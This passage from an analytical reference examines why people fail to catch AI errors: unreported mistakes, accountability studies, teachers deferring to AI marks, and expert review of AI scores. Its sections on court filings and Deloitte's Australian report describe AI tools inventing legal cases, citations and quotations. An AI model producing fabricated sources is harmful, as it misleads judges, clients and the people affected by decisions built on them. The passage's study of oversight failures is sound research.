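Lijo states that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It tested one model on planted errors. The instructions also required the model to count the full cost of a missed error, so the experiment did not cover a reviewer who ignores harm to others.

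### Errors that nobody reports

Reviewers who trust an AI too much could correct themselves if they heard about the errors they missed, but they often don't hear about errors that harm someone else. Suppose a teacher approves a wrong mark awarded by an AI. A student who doesn't know that an AI marked the answer may assume that an examiner considered it and see no reason to question the mark. A student who does question it may not know the mark scheme well enough to recognise the error, or may recognise it and decide that a complaint isn't worth the trouble. If the student does complain, an appeals office may correct the mark without telling the teacher.

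These losses multiply. Suppose 60% of students with a wrong mark know that an AI was involved, 30% of those recognise the error, and 40% of those complain. If nobody else complains, only 7.2% of the missed errors lead to a complaint. The teacher in the earlier 600-answer example missed 12 errors and would receive about one complaint on average. A teacher who accepted all 600 marks without looking would miss 30 and receive about two. The first teacher would have a 41% chance of receiving no complaints and the second an 11% chance, so a term without complaints is only weak evidence that a teacher checked the marks well.

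Complaints are also a biased sample of the errors. A student who received a 6 for an answer worth a 4 is unlikely to object, and an applicant who loses a university place to that student cannot know why. A teacher who relied only on complaints might conclude that the AI marks too harshly when it is just as often too generous.

Qi and Wang describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, because they verify selectively and explore too little. Lijo calculates that to justify not checking, someone would first have to check 352 outputs thoroughly and find no errors, which would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold. A year without complaints can't replace this check, because most of the errors that drew no complaint could have gone unrecognised.

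Missing complaints also weaken liability. Suppose the teacher in the first example had to pay the student's full £200 loss whenever a missed error led to a claim. Careful checking would be worthwhile for the teacher only if the share of missed errors that led to a claim exceeded

[*c*/(*p* × *d*) − *L*] / *E*.

| Error rate | Share of missed errors that must lead to a claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% |
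| 5% | 7.5% |
| 2% | 22.5% |
| 1% | 47.5% |
| 0.5% | 97.5% |

With 7.2% of students complaining, liability would fall just short at a 5% error rate and far short at 1%. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal its automated denials, although that figure covers both correct and wrong denials.

### Does professional duty close the gap?

However, teachers and doctors care about their students and patients. They may check carefully because they feel responsible for the result, even if nobody would trace an error to them.

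The model can include such a sense of duty by having the teacher count a share of the student's loss as their own. The arithmetic is then the same as for liability. At an error rate of 5%, it supports the objection, because a teacher will check carefully if £1 of harm to the student matters to them as much as losing 8p of their own money, and most teachers probably care at least that much. At an error rate of 1%, however, the student's loss has to matter nearly half as much to the teacher as their own, and at 0.5% it has to matter almost equally.

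Missing feedback can undermine duty too, because a teacher decides whether to check marks based on the error rate they believe. A teacher who would care enough to check if they knew that 5% of the marks were wrong may not check if they think only 1% are. Duty can also be a reason not to check. The minute saved on a mark may go into preparing a lesson, and a conscientious teacher may reasonably think that their thirty waiting students need the lesson more.

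The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative advises managers that professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Its article offers no experiment to support this. None of the experiments described so far tested it directly by keeping the task and pay the same and varying only the harm a missed error did to someone else.

The available evidence on stakes is mixed. Lijo cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weighed the effort of checking against what was at stake. But a bonus made no meaningful difference when people checked values from company reports in a study by Beck and colleagues, nor did payments for accuracy in the radiology experiment. Those payments changed what the reviewer stood to gain, and someone who ignores a bonus of less than a pound might still take great care over a patient.

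Evidence from doctors suggests that a professional duty does not guarantee a careful check. Cigna's doctors signed denials too quickly to act on any concern for the patient. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed most of the planted errors. But most of them also thought the drafts were safe, so they may have cared about patients but seen little reason to read more closely.

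## Unclear responsibility for the output

An exam board can appoint a teacher to review every AI mark and still leave it unclear who is responsible for a wrong one. "Accountability" can mean having to check the mark, having to justify how one checked it, or having to answer for the harm if a student loses out. These duties may fall to different people. For example, the teacher might have to check the marks without ever being asked how, while the exam board has to answer to a student who lost a university place.

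Whether anyone checks the output depends on whether someone is assigned to do it. Monitoring accountability, which means expecting to have to justify the check to someone else, may affect how carefully that person does it. Responsibility for the harm an error causes matters most to the student, who wants the mark corrected. It can motivate the teacher only if errors are discovered, and many never are.

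### When having to justify a decision improves it

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research on how people judge and choose when they expect to explain themselves. It found no general benefit from this expectation. People tend to think harder and more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to someone whose views they don't know. That person should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how people reached their judgement than about a particular result.

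A teacher could meet most of these conditions when checking AI marks. Before the teacher starts, the exam board might explain that a senior examiner will pick some answers and ask how the teacher checked them. The teacher doesn't know which answers the examiner will pick or what the examiner thinks of the AI, so the best preparation is to read the answers properly.

Small changes to this arrangement can undo the benefit. If the teacher knows that the head of department thinks highly of the AI, agreeing with its marks is the easy way to please the head. If the examiner asks only after the teacher has approved all 600 marks, the teacher is likely to look for reasons why those approvals were right. Lerner and Tetlock call this defensive bolstering.

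Accountability can increase a bias when the biased choice is the easiest one to justify. "The system gave it a 6" may be a safer defence than "I thought it deserved an 8", especially if the school asks for written reasons only when a teacher changes a mark. A teacher under pressure to justify every decision might accept more wrong marks. Accountability also can't supply missing knowledge, so it should help a teacher who is skimming more than one who doesn't know the history.

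*Do the Right Thing* describes a test of accountability in which account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information. It could also lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to. Hall (2015) lists other problems that researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

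### Accountability with an automated aid

The aid used by the students in the simulated cockpit described earlier sometimes missed events and sometimes gave wrong advice. In a later experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants they would have to answer for how well they did. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. The researchers attributed omissions to reduced vigilance, and commission errors partly to people ignoring other information and partly to their believing the aid's judgement was better than their own.

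*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit in a simulated combat task where 52 students identified targets with help from a decision aid. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more identification errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable.

Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and made some of them accountable, which had no significant effect on performance. But the researchers later found in the same data that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did better.

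Pilots may already expect to answer for their flying, which could explain why an experimenter's instruction adds little. The second result does not show that feeling accountable made the pilots careful, because careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Organisations can assign accountability but can't directly make people feel accountable, so they need to know whether assigning it changes what people do.

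Software can also weaken a person's sense of responsibility, a concern that *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* raises about decision aids. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka gives some evidence from the earlier cockpit experiment. Participants who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (around 0.6). However, the analysis included only 39 people's answers, which they gave after the flights.

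### Two people on the same check

The same NASA report describes a test of whether adding a second reviewer catches more errors. The 144 students in the test formed 48 crews of two and 48 crews of one. Each crew flew four simulated flights with an aid that missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. In the two-person crews, both people had to watch for events. The pilot also steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot worked through multiplication problems that stood in for other duties.

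Crews of two did no better than one person alone. Across the whole experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and crew size had no significant effect on either figure. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or about 0.6 of the six events. The lack of a detectable improvement suggests that the co-pilots added much less than a second independent check would have.

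Skitka also tried telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither made a significant difference. Teaching participants about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not reduce omissions.

The experiment did not establish why the second person added so little. Social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, may be one reason. In an experiment that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as when working alone. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, which could have distracted them. NASA ran a related simulation with professional crews of two, who made the same kinds of error, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

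Reviewers of exam marks usually work one after another, which creates further problems. If each reviewer catches 60% of the errors they see, the first will leave, on average, 12 of the 30 wrong marks in the 600 answers. A second reviewer who is equally good and fully independent would reduce this to 4.8.

That calculation fails if either reviewer checks less carefully because of the other. The first may expect the second to catch any mistakes, and the second may take the first one's approval as evidence that the mark is right. If both catch less than 37% of the errors they see, together they leave more wrong marks uncorrected than one careful reviewer would. With three reviewers, the threshold is 26%.

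The second reviewer may have good reason to be less suspicious. After the first has corrected 18 marks, only 12 of the 600 are wrong, an error rate of 2%. The rational reviewer in the earlier table catches 36% of errors at that rate, leaving 7.7 wrong marks instead of 4.8. The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to catch. If neither reviewer knows enough about the Treaty of Versailles, both will miss the same mistake.

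A second reviewer also reduces what the first stands to lose by missing an error. In the previous section, a careful check cost the teacher 50p of their time and brought them an average benefit of 12.5p. If a colleague will later catch 60% of the errors the teacher misses, that benefit falls to 5p. It falls further if the school blames only the last person to sign.

### Six experiments on monitoring accountability

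Research on generative AI now addresses monitoring accountability directly. *When Humans Stop Thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 participants. It defines complacency as intentionally neglecting to validate an AI's output, a narrower definition than the one used in this reference.

Participants imagined themselves in a service job, read the correct information and then reviewed AI-generated work based on it. In the first experiment, the high-accountability group learned that they were responsible for thoroughly verifying the content. They also had to submit it to their manager and justify their decisions before it could go to the client. The low-accountability group was responsible only for basic verification, and no manager would review their work. The later experiments used similar instructions.

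The table shows the AI's error in each experiment and how accountable each group felt afterwards, apparently on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Study | Task | AI's error | Felt accountability, high and low groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Social media posts for a clothes shop | Said the shop never closed; said all orders shipped free | 6.07 and 5.63 |
| 1B | Report on customer feedback | Said customers liked the colour options, which no review mentioned | 6.03 and 4.87 |
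| 2 | Email about a car sale | Said an online-only offer also applied in the showroom | 6.32 and 3.56 |
| 3 | Refund request | Left out the customer's missing charger | 5.63 and 4.75 |
| 4 | Clinic schedule | Left out a break the doctor had asked for | 6.04 and 3.66 |
| 5 | Letter about a television warranty | Blamed the customer's power supply and ignored a possible defect | 5.96 and 5.14 |

In Study 1A, participants who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, by 0.30 points for each point lower in accountability. Each extra point of complacency multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong post by about 1.8 for the post about opening hours and 1.6 for the one about the shipping offer. The study also included two accurate posts. Complacency had no significant link with accepting those, so complacent participants were not just approving everything more often.

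Study 1B repeated the test with 160 people who worked in retail, 42 of them for more than ten years. The links between felt accountability, complacency and accepting the wrong report appeared again. Work experience made no significant difference to complacency or to whether participants accepted the report.

In Study 2, Le and Kunz tried to separate complacency from over-reliance, which they define as deferring to an AI because one believes it is more expert. Participants who felt less accountable were more complacent but not more over-reliant. They conclude that accountability affects decisions mainly through complacency. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the effect through complacency and the effect through over-reliance ran from −0.003 to 0.21, so the data don't quite rule out that the two effects are equal.

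Study 3 varied the work as well as the accountability instructions. Some participants read a detailed five-step refund procedure, and others read a simplified one. Some imagined several urgent tasks waiting, and others imagined only a few requests and no other deadlines. The effect in the next table is the rise in complacency for each one-point fall in felt accountability.

| Task complexity | Task load | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
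|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.30 |
| Low | High | 0.001 | −0.22 to 0.23 |
| High | Low | 0.12 | −0.10 to 0.33 |
| High | High | 0.37 | 0.15 to 0.59 |

Only the combination of a complex task and a heavy load had a clear effect on complacency. A teacher checking essays between lessons probably faces both. This evidence is thin, though, because the interaction only just reached statistical significance, and adding all the task variables raised the explained variance in complacency only from 14% to 16%.

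Study 4 tested whether teamwork weakens human oversight of AI. Some participants read that their work depended on colleagues and that errors could disrupt the team. Others worked alone and read that errors would have minimal impact. More complacent participants were less willing to oversee the AI's output when their work depended on colleagues (an effect of −0.21 per point of complacency), but not when they worked alone (0.05).

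In a blog post, Kunz and Le suggest this happens because people assume someone else will catch the error. That fits the crew research, but the instructions changed the consequences of an error as well as the teamwork. Interdependence also made no detectable difference to how willing participants with average complacency were to check. The experiment measured people's willingness to check, which may differ from how well they check.

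### Answering for outcomes or for procedure

Study 5 compared two ways of evaluating employees. Some participants expected to be evaluated on whether they followed the company's procedure for warranty claims, whatever the result. Others expected to be evaluated on the result, including whether the customer was satisfied. A wrong letter could leave the customer without a repair, so this scenario is the closest to a wrong exam mark.

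More complacent participants were more inclined to go along with the AI's error when they were held accountable for procedure (0.43 per point of complacency), but not when they were held accountable for outcomes (−0.09). Le and Kunz suggest that people accountable for procedure may think they have checked the substance when they have only completed the steps. They recommend that firms hold employees accountable for outcomes.

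The result does not fully support the recommendation. Holding participants accountable for outcomes weakened the effect of complacency but did not detectably reduce errors overall. At an average level of complacency, these participants were no less inclined to accept the error than the others.

It also seems to conflict with Lerner and Tetlock, who favoured audiences interested in process. Part of the conflict is that "process accountability" means explaining how one reached a judgement in their review, but meant following company rules in Study 5. A teacher can follow a procedure by ticking a box marked "answer read", but has to think about the answer to explain to a senior examiner why it deserves a 6. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that support process accountability, but also identifies gaps in them.

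Outcome accountability works less well when errors are hidden, because someone has to discover the outcome. In the previous section's example, only 7.2% of missed errors led to a complaint. A school that judged its reviewers by complaints would be judging them largely on whether anyone happened to notice their mistakes.

### Is missing accountability the main cause?

Le and Kunz call the lack of monitoring accountability "the primary driver" of complacency. Their results support the weaker claim that people who feel less accountable tend to be more complacent.

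The analysis limits the causal claim. Le and Kunz assigned the instructions at random, but their regressions appear to use how accountable each participant felt, since they describe reversing the scores on the perceived accountability scale before the analysis. Those feelings were not randomly assigned, and a conscientious person might report both feeling accountable and checking carefully, whatever the instructions. Mosier and colleagues' study of pilots has the same problem.

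In Study 1A the instructions hardly changed the feeling, with the two groups differing by 0.44 points. Even if the whole link between the feeling and complacency were causal, the instructions would have changed complacency by only about 0.13 points. In Study 2, where the groups differed by 2.76 points, the same calculation gives about 0.8 points.

The instructions also combined two of the three kinds of responsibility. The high group had to justify its decisions, but it also had to verify everything thoroughly, while the low group had to do only a basic check. Participants in the low group who checked less were following their instructions. The experiments therefore can't show how much difference justification makes when the checking task stays the same.

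An organisation would most want to know whether accountability reduces the number of errors people accept, but the article gives no acceptance rates for the two groups. In Study 1A, once the model accounts for complacency, felt accountability has no significant direct effect on accepting either wrong post. Accountability could still work entirely through complacency, but for the shipping post the direct effect was −0.28 and the indirect effect 0.14. Adding them gives a rough total of −0.14, which would mean that people who felt *less* accountable were slightly less likely to accept the error. That total is probably indistinguishable from zero, and it provides little evidence that accountability is a primary driver of whether people accept errors.

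Other factors mattered at least as much in several of the studies. In Study 4, felt accountability alone explained 4% of the variation in complacency. Adding over-reliance raised this to 15%, and over-reliance had the larger coefficient (0.32 against 0.13). Study 3 showed a similar pattern, but accountability had the larger coefficient in Study 5. Among the retail workers in Study 1B, each extra point of perceived readiness to use AI doubled the odds of accepting the wrong report, about the same increase as for each extra point of complacency.

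These figures make it hard to accept Kunz and Le's statement that the main cause is "not overconfidence in AI". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states more cautiously that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

Le and Kunz acknowledge that role-playing in a simplified online scenario can't fully reproduce professional behaviour, and they call for studies in real firms. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Participants had no customer to disappoint, which could have made them careless, but checking was also easier because they had only a few outputs and the scenario included the correct information. A teacher with 600 answers has much more to read and more at stake.

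### When the nearest person takes the blame

Naming one responsible person might avoid the problems of shared review, but it can also place blame on someone who had little chance of preventing the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

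One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, but operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The operators received much of the blame, although other people had designed the light.

AI marking could create a similar arrangement without anyone intending it. Suppose a school gives a teacher only 20 seconds to approve each AI mark. The teacher signs a statement that a human has checked every mark. When a student finds an error, the school can point to the signature. The teacher did approve the mark, but the school set the time limit and the software company decided what the teacher saw on the screen.

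An obvious reply to Elish's argument is that someone still has to be responsible for the check. If the school responded by making everyone jointly responsible, it would recreate the conditions in which each reviewer relies on the others. Kunz and Le recommend making one person clearly responsible for AI monitoring, even when a team shares the work. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) compares following an aid without checking it to negligence, and a teacher who had an hour for ten answers and read none of them would deserve to be called negligent.

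Both arguments can be right if responsibility follows control. The teacher can be responsible for how they used the time and information they had, the manager for allowing 20 seconds per answer, and the supplier for known faults in its software. Each decision still has a named owner, but the school can't use the teacher's signature to answer questions about its own choices. Elish's argument is strongest where an organisation assigns the check without giving the reviewer the means to do it, and weakest where the reviewer could easily have checked.

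### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who file AI-invented citations could usually have found out in a few minutes that the cases don't exist. The lawyer who signs a filing is also personally answerable for it to a judge, who can demand an explanation.

In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline. A colleague signed the filing without reading the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He said that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that the lawyers had a duty to make sure their filings were accurate. The lawyers had also stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

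The practice continued after the fine. By late 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed several hundred decisions about such material from courts around the world, many involving people who had no lawyer. Some penalties had grown. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were invented.

*Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, shows how an error can get past several people. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who used it in a brief without knowing where the research came from. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong. The retired judge handling the dispute was interested enough in the cited cases to look them up, and found that some did not exist.

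In May 2025 he ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 towards the other side's costs and declined to punish any individual lawyer. Each group had assumed that the other's work was sound, so he had some reason to hold the firms as a whole responsible. Elish's crumple zone does not describe this outcome well, since the firms paid rather than the individual lawyers.

These cases also bear on the claim about a primary driver, because they show that a duty to check and a serious penalty for failing are not always enough. Few reviewers are more accountable than a lawyer who signs a court filing, yet lawyers have continued to submit invented cases. Some of them apparently did not realise that an AI could invent a case, so they saw no reason to check. Accountability may still help, since nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers have caught before filing.

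Courts also have an advantage over exam boards, where nobody has the job of arguing against a mark. In court, the opposing lawyer has every reason to look up a doubtful citation, and the judge may look it up too.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Responsibility was harder to trace when the consulting firm Deloitte produced a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department paid about A$440,000 for a review of the heavily automated system it used to penalise job seekers who missed their obligations. After the department published the report in mid-2025, Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

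In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, GPT-4o, in part of the work. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that readers could not trust recommendations based on a flawed method that Deloitte had not originally disclosed.

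Several people at Deloitte and in the department had an opportunity to check the references before publication. Deloitte also had its own framework for trustworthy AI, which Le and Kunz recommend in both their article and their blog post as a model for making employees accountable for how they use AI.

The partial refund settled who would answer to the client, but it left unclear who had to check the references and why the check failed. None of the refund went to the job seekers whose payments depended on the system under review. To recover any loss caused by bad advice in the report, they would have had to show that the advice was wrong and that it had affected a decision about them. An outside academic who happened to know the literature found the errors, and neither Deloitte nor the department had asked him to check the report.

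## Experiments with teachers checking AI marks

Few experiments have tested how teachers respond to wrong AI marks. In the largest, 1,339 working teachers in Greece responded to a mark that was always wrong (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*). Megalokonomou's remark about "the standard reassurance" is based on this experiment.

### One exercise and a wrong mark

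Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek. The student had answered five parts, and a checklist showed which were right. The exercise came with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and the teacher entered the mark they thought it deserved. The median teacher finished the whole survey in 7.2 minutes.

The researchers told teachers, at random, that either a colleague or an AI grading system had proposed the 5. They also randomly varied whether the checklist showed four parts right or only one. The 5 was three points too harsh when four parts were right, because the fair mark was 8, and three points too lenient when one part was right, because the fair mark was 2.

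The main outcome was the grading fairness gap, the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

If the fair mark is 8, a teacher who leaves the AI's mark of 5 unchanged has a gap of 3, and one who raises it to 7 has a gap of 1. A teacher who raises it to 9 also has a gap of 1, because the gap doesn't depend on whether the mark is too high or too low.

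| | Harsh mark (fair mark 8) | Lenient mark (fair mark 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 677 | 662 |
| Average gap, colleague's mark | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Average gap, AI's mark | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Difference between the averages | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Adjusted difference | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

The adjusted difference controls for each teacher's subject, county and personal characteristics, including how generously they had marked an earlier exercise. Teachers corrected a harsh proposed mark less if they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no detectable difference when the mark was lenient.

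### How much did the AI label matter?

Goulas and colleagues put the effect on harsh marks at 22%, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by the gap of 1.38 when the marks were labelled as a colleague's. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%, so the estimate depends noticeably on the adjustment. Both calculations are legitimate, but adjusting for the small chance differences that random assignment leaves between groups often gives a more precise estimate. The confidence interval around the 22% figure runs from about 8% to 36%.

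If every teacher had either left the harsh mark at 5 or raised it to 8, the averages would imply that 46 in 100 students kept the wrong mark when it came from a colleague and 53 in 100 when it came from an AI. The AI label would account for 7 of those 53 students, or 10 using the adjusted difference. The teachers could actually choose any mark from 0 to 10, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.

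Most of the failure was therefore not specific to AI. When teachers thought a colleague had proposed the 5, they still ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark, which is 87% of the gap under the AI label. If its teachers behaved like these, a school that replaced its marking software with a human first marker could expect much the same problem.

No group marked the exercise without a proposed mark, so it is less clear that the proposed mark caused the whole 1.38-point gap. Some teachers may have disagreed with the fair mark used as the benchmark, for example because they gave partial credit for a wrong answer. Their marks on an exercise before the experiment had a standard deviation of more than 2 points, although that exercise varied by subject. Goulas and colleagues repeated their analysis with the fair mark one point higher and one point lower, and the label had a similar effect. This strengthens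 the comparison between AI and colleague, but doesn't show how much of the overall gap was ordinary disagreement.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an experiment that included people working without AI. Experienced tutors and members of the public judged how well tutors had responded to students. When a wrong AI verdict appeared on its own, the experienced tutors were wrong 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5%. People who worked without AI suggestions were wrong significantly less often on the same kind of question, so the wrong advice itself caused errors in that task.

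### Lenient marks were harder to correct

Goulas and colleagues write that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well", which is true only when comparing marks labelled as the AI's with marks labelled as a colleague's. Under both labels, the average gap was larger for lenient marks than for harsh ones, and more than 60% of the original three-point error remained. They also write that scepticism about lenient AI marks led teachers to "fully close the gap", which does not fit an average gap of 1.81 points.

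A general tendency to mark generously could explain part of this. It would encourage a teacher to raise a harsh 5 towards the fair mark of 8, but discourage them from cutting a lenient 5 to 2. Complaints are also least likely to reveal overgenerous marks.

The claim that the AI label matters only for harsh marks is also less certain than it looks. The confidence interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include 0.30, the effect found for harsh marks. The claim depends on whether the two effects differ. The difference between them is 0.41, and a rough calculation that treats them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.15 to 0.96, which includes zero. Goulas and colleagues report a statistically significant difference when they analysed all the teachers together. A combined analysis can be more precise than the rough calculation, but the result seems to depend on the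 method of analysis.

The public registration adds to the uncertainty. In *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned to recruit 600 teachers and compare how closely they followed a human or AI first grader. The entry mentions "different hypothetical scenarios" but does not mention harsh and lenient errors or a fair mark. Part of the entry is not public, so the researchers may have planned the split between harsh and lenient errors in advance. The change of outcome matters less because, for marks between 5 and 8, each point closer to the proposed 5 is a point further from the fair 8.

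Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is much broader than the experiment supports. Teachers deferred more to the AI only when its mark was too low, and their stated opinions of AI were mostly worse than their opinions of colleagues.

### Are confident users worse reviewers?

The AI label significantly widened the gap on harsh marks among teachers younger than 51 (by 0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their technological skills highly (0.49). The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those without a postgraduate degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology.

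The subgroup results do not establish Megalokonomou's claim, made to Monash University, that the people promoting AI in schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors". An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the effects do not differ significantly between the groups. Goulas and colleagues also urge caution because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

The estimates also compare the two labels within each group, not the groups' ability to correct an AI. For example, if younger teachers left an average gap of 0.9 on a colleague's harsh mark and 1.4 on an AI's, while older teachers left 1.8 on both, the label would affect only the younger teachers, but they would still correct the AI better than the older ones. A school deciding who should review AI marks would need to know each group's gap under the AI label, not how much the label changed it.

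### Did teachers think the AI was more competent?

After entering their mark, teachers rated the first grader's ability, intentions, fairness, sense of responsibility and the clarity of its reasoning, from −5 to +5. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step. For perceived ability, the calculation is

indirect effect = *a* × *b*,

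where *a* is how much the AI label changes the ability rating, and *b* is how much the gap changes with each extra point of rated ability when the label stays the same.

For harsh marks, the indirect effect was 0.218 points through ability and 0.143 points through responsibility. The other three indirect effects were not statistically significant. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers thought the AI was more competent and so left more of its harsh mark in place. If this explanation is right, both *a* and *b* are positive.

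But they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithms for both harsh and lenient marks. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) likewise quotes Megalokonomou as saying that teachers rated AI "less fair, less competent, and less accountable". If so, *a* is negative, and the indirect effect can be positive only if *b* is negative too. That would mean, contrary to the proposed explanation, that teachers who thought less of the grader left a larger gap.

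Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a grader look competent. This could explain why the AI's disadvantage in perceived ability was smaller for harsh marks, but not why that disadvantage became an advantage. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics might have reversed the sign of *a*, but the article does not show that it did.

Another difficulty is that the researchers asked for the mark first, so that questions about the grader would not influence it. But as the website Silicon Canals points out, a teacher who has just let a mark stand has a reason to rate its source highly. The mark could therefore have affected the rating, rather than the reverse. Goulas and colleagues call the mediation results suggestive because some unmeasured factor could affect both the mark and the rating.

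Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the total effect to perceived ability and about 47% to responsibility. These shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the researchers analysed each one separately. They also divided by a total effect of 0.30, although the direct and indirect effects for each rating add up to about 0.34. Dividing by 0.34 instead reduces the share for ability to about 64%.

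Megalokonomou told Dolan that the teachers' distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade (−1.03 on the same scale) and had ethical reservations about it (−1.33), even though 48% used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. A sceptical group can therefore still defer to an AI, but these averages don't show whether the most sceptical teachers deferred less than the others. When Beck and colleagues asked people to check values from company reports, the most sceptical did defer less.

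### Noticing an error and correcting it

The checklist made the fair mark easy to work out, and Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore measured teachers' reluctance to overrule a source. Ordinary marking also involves ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue. The errors were not hidden, and each teacher marked only one exercise, so neither the rarity of errors nor a long session could have affected the result.

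Every proposed mark was also wrong, so the experiment could not measure a false alarm rate, meaning how often teachers change correct marks. A teacher who added three points to every mark would have appeared to correct the harsh ones perfectly. The results also don't show whether teachers who left the 5 in place overlooked the discrepancy or noticed it and deferred to the AI.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured doubt and correction separately. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan and asked each to rate 12 videos on ten qualities, first without the AI. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own ratings.

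The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with planted errors that differed from the original by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. The analysis covers 26 planted errors and 80 correct scores, meaning those within a point of the reference rating. An expert counted as catching an error if they gave it an agreement rating of 1 or 2.

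| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| All | 44% |
| AI's score too high | 51% |
| AI's score too low | 40% |
| Off by 2 points | 29% |
| Off by 3 points | 41% |
| Off by 4 points | 55% |

The experts also disagreed with 10% of the correct scores. They missed nearly half of even the largest possible errors, which were four points (a 1 where the AI had given a 5, or the reverse). Some may have had doubts, though, because the measure counts a response at the midpoint, 3, as a miss.

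The experts caught fewer of the scores that were too low. This resembles the Greek teachers' deference to harsh AI marks, but the Greek teachers left a larger gap on lenient marks overall, and EduPanel had no human label for comparison. There were only 9 errors of one kind and 17 of the other, so the difference may just reflect which errors the researchers planted.

### What an AUC of 0.77 means

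Dong and colleagues summarise the experts' detection with an AUC of 0.77. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. Each point on the curve represents a different criterion for what counts as a flag, such as only an agreement rating of 1, or any rating up to 3.

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen agreement rating for a planted error is lower than one for a correct score, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The experts' AUC of 0.77 is therefore not the share of errors they caught, which was 44%. In the bell-curve model used for the exam reviewer, that detection rate and their 10% false-alarm rate put the curves for right and wrong outputs about 1.1 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.5 for the reviewer.

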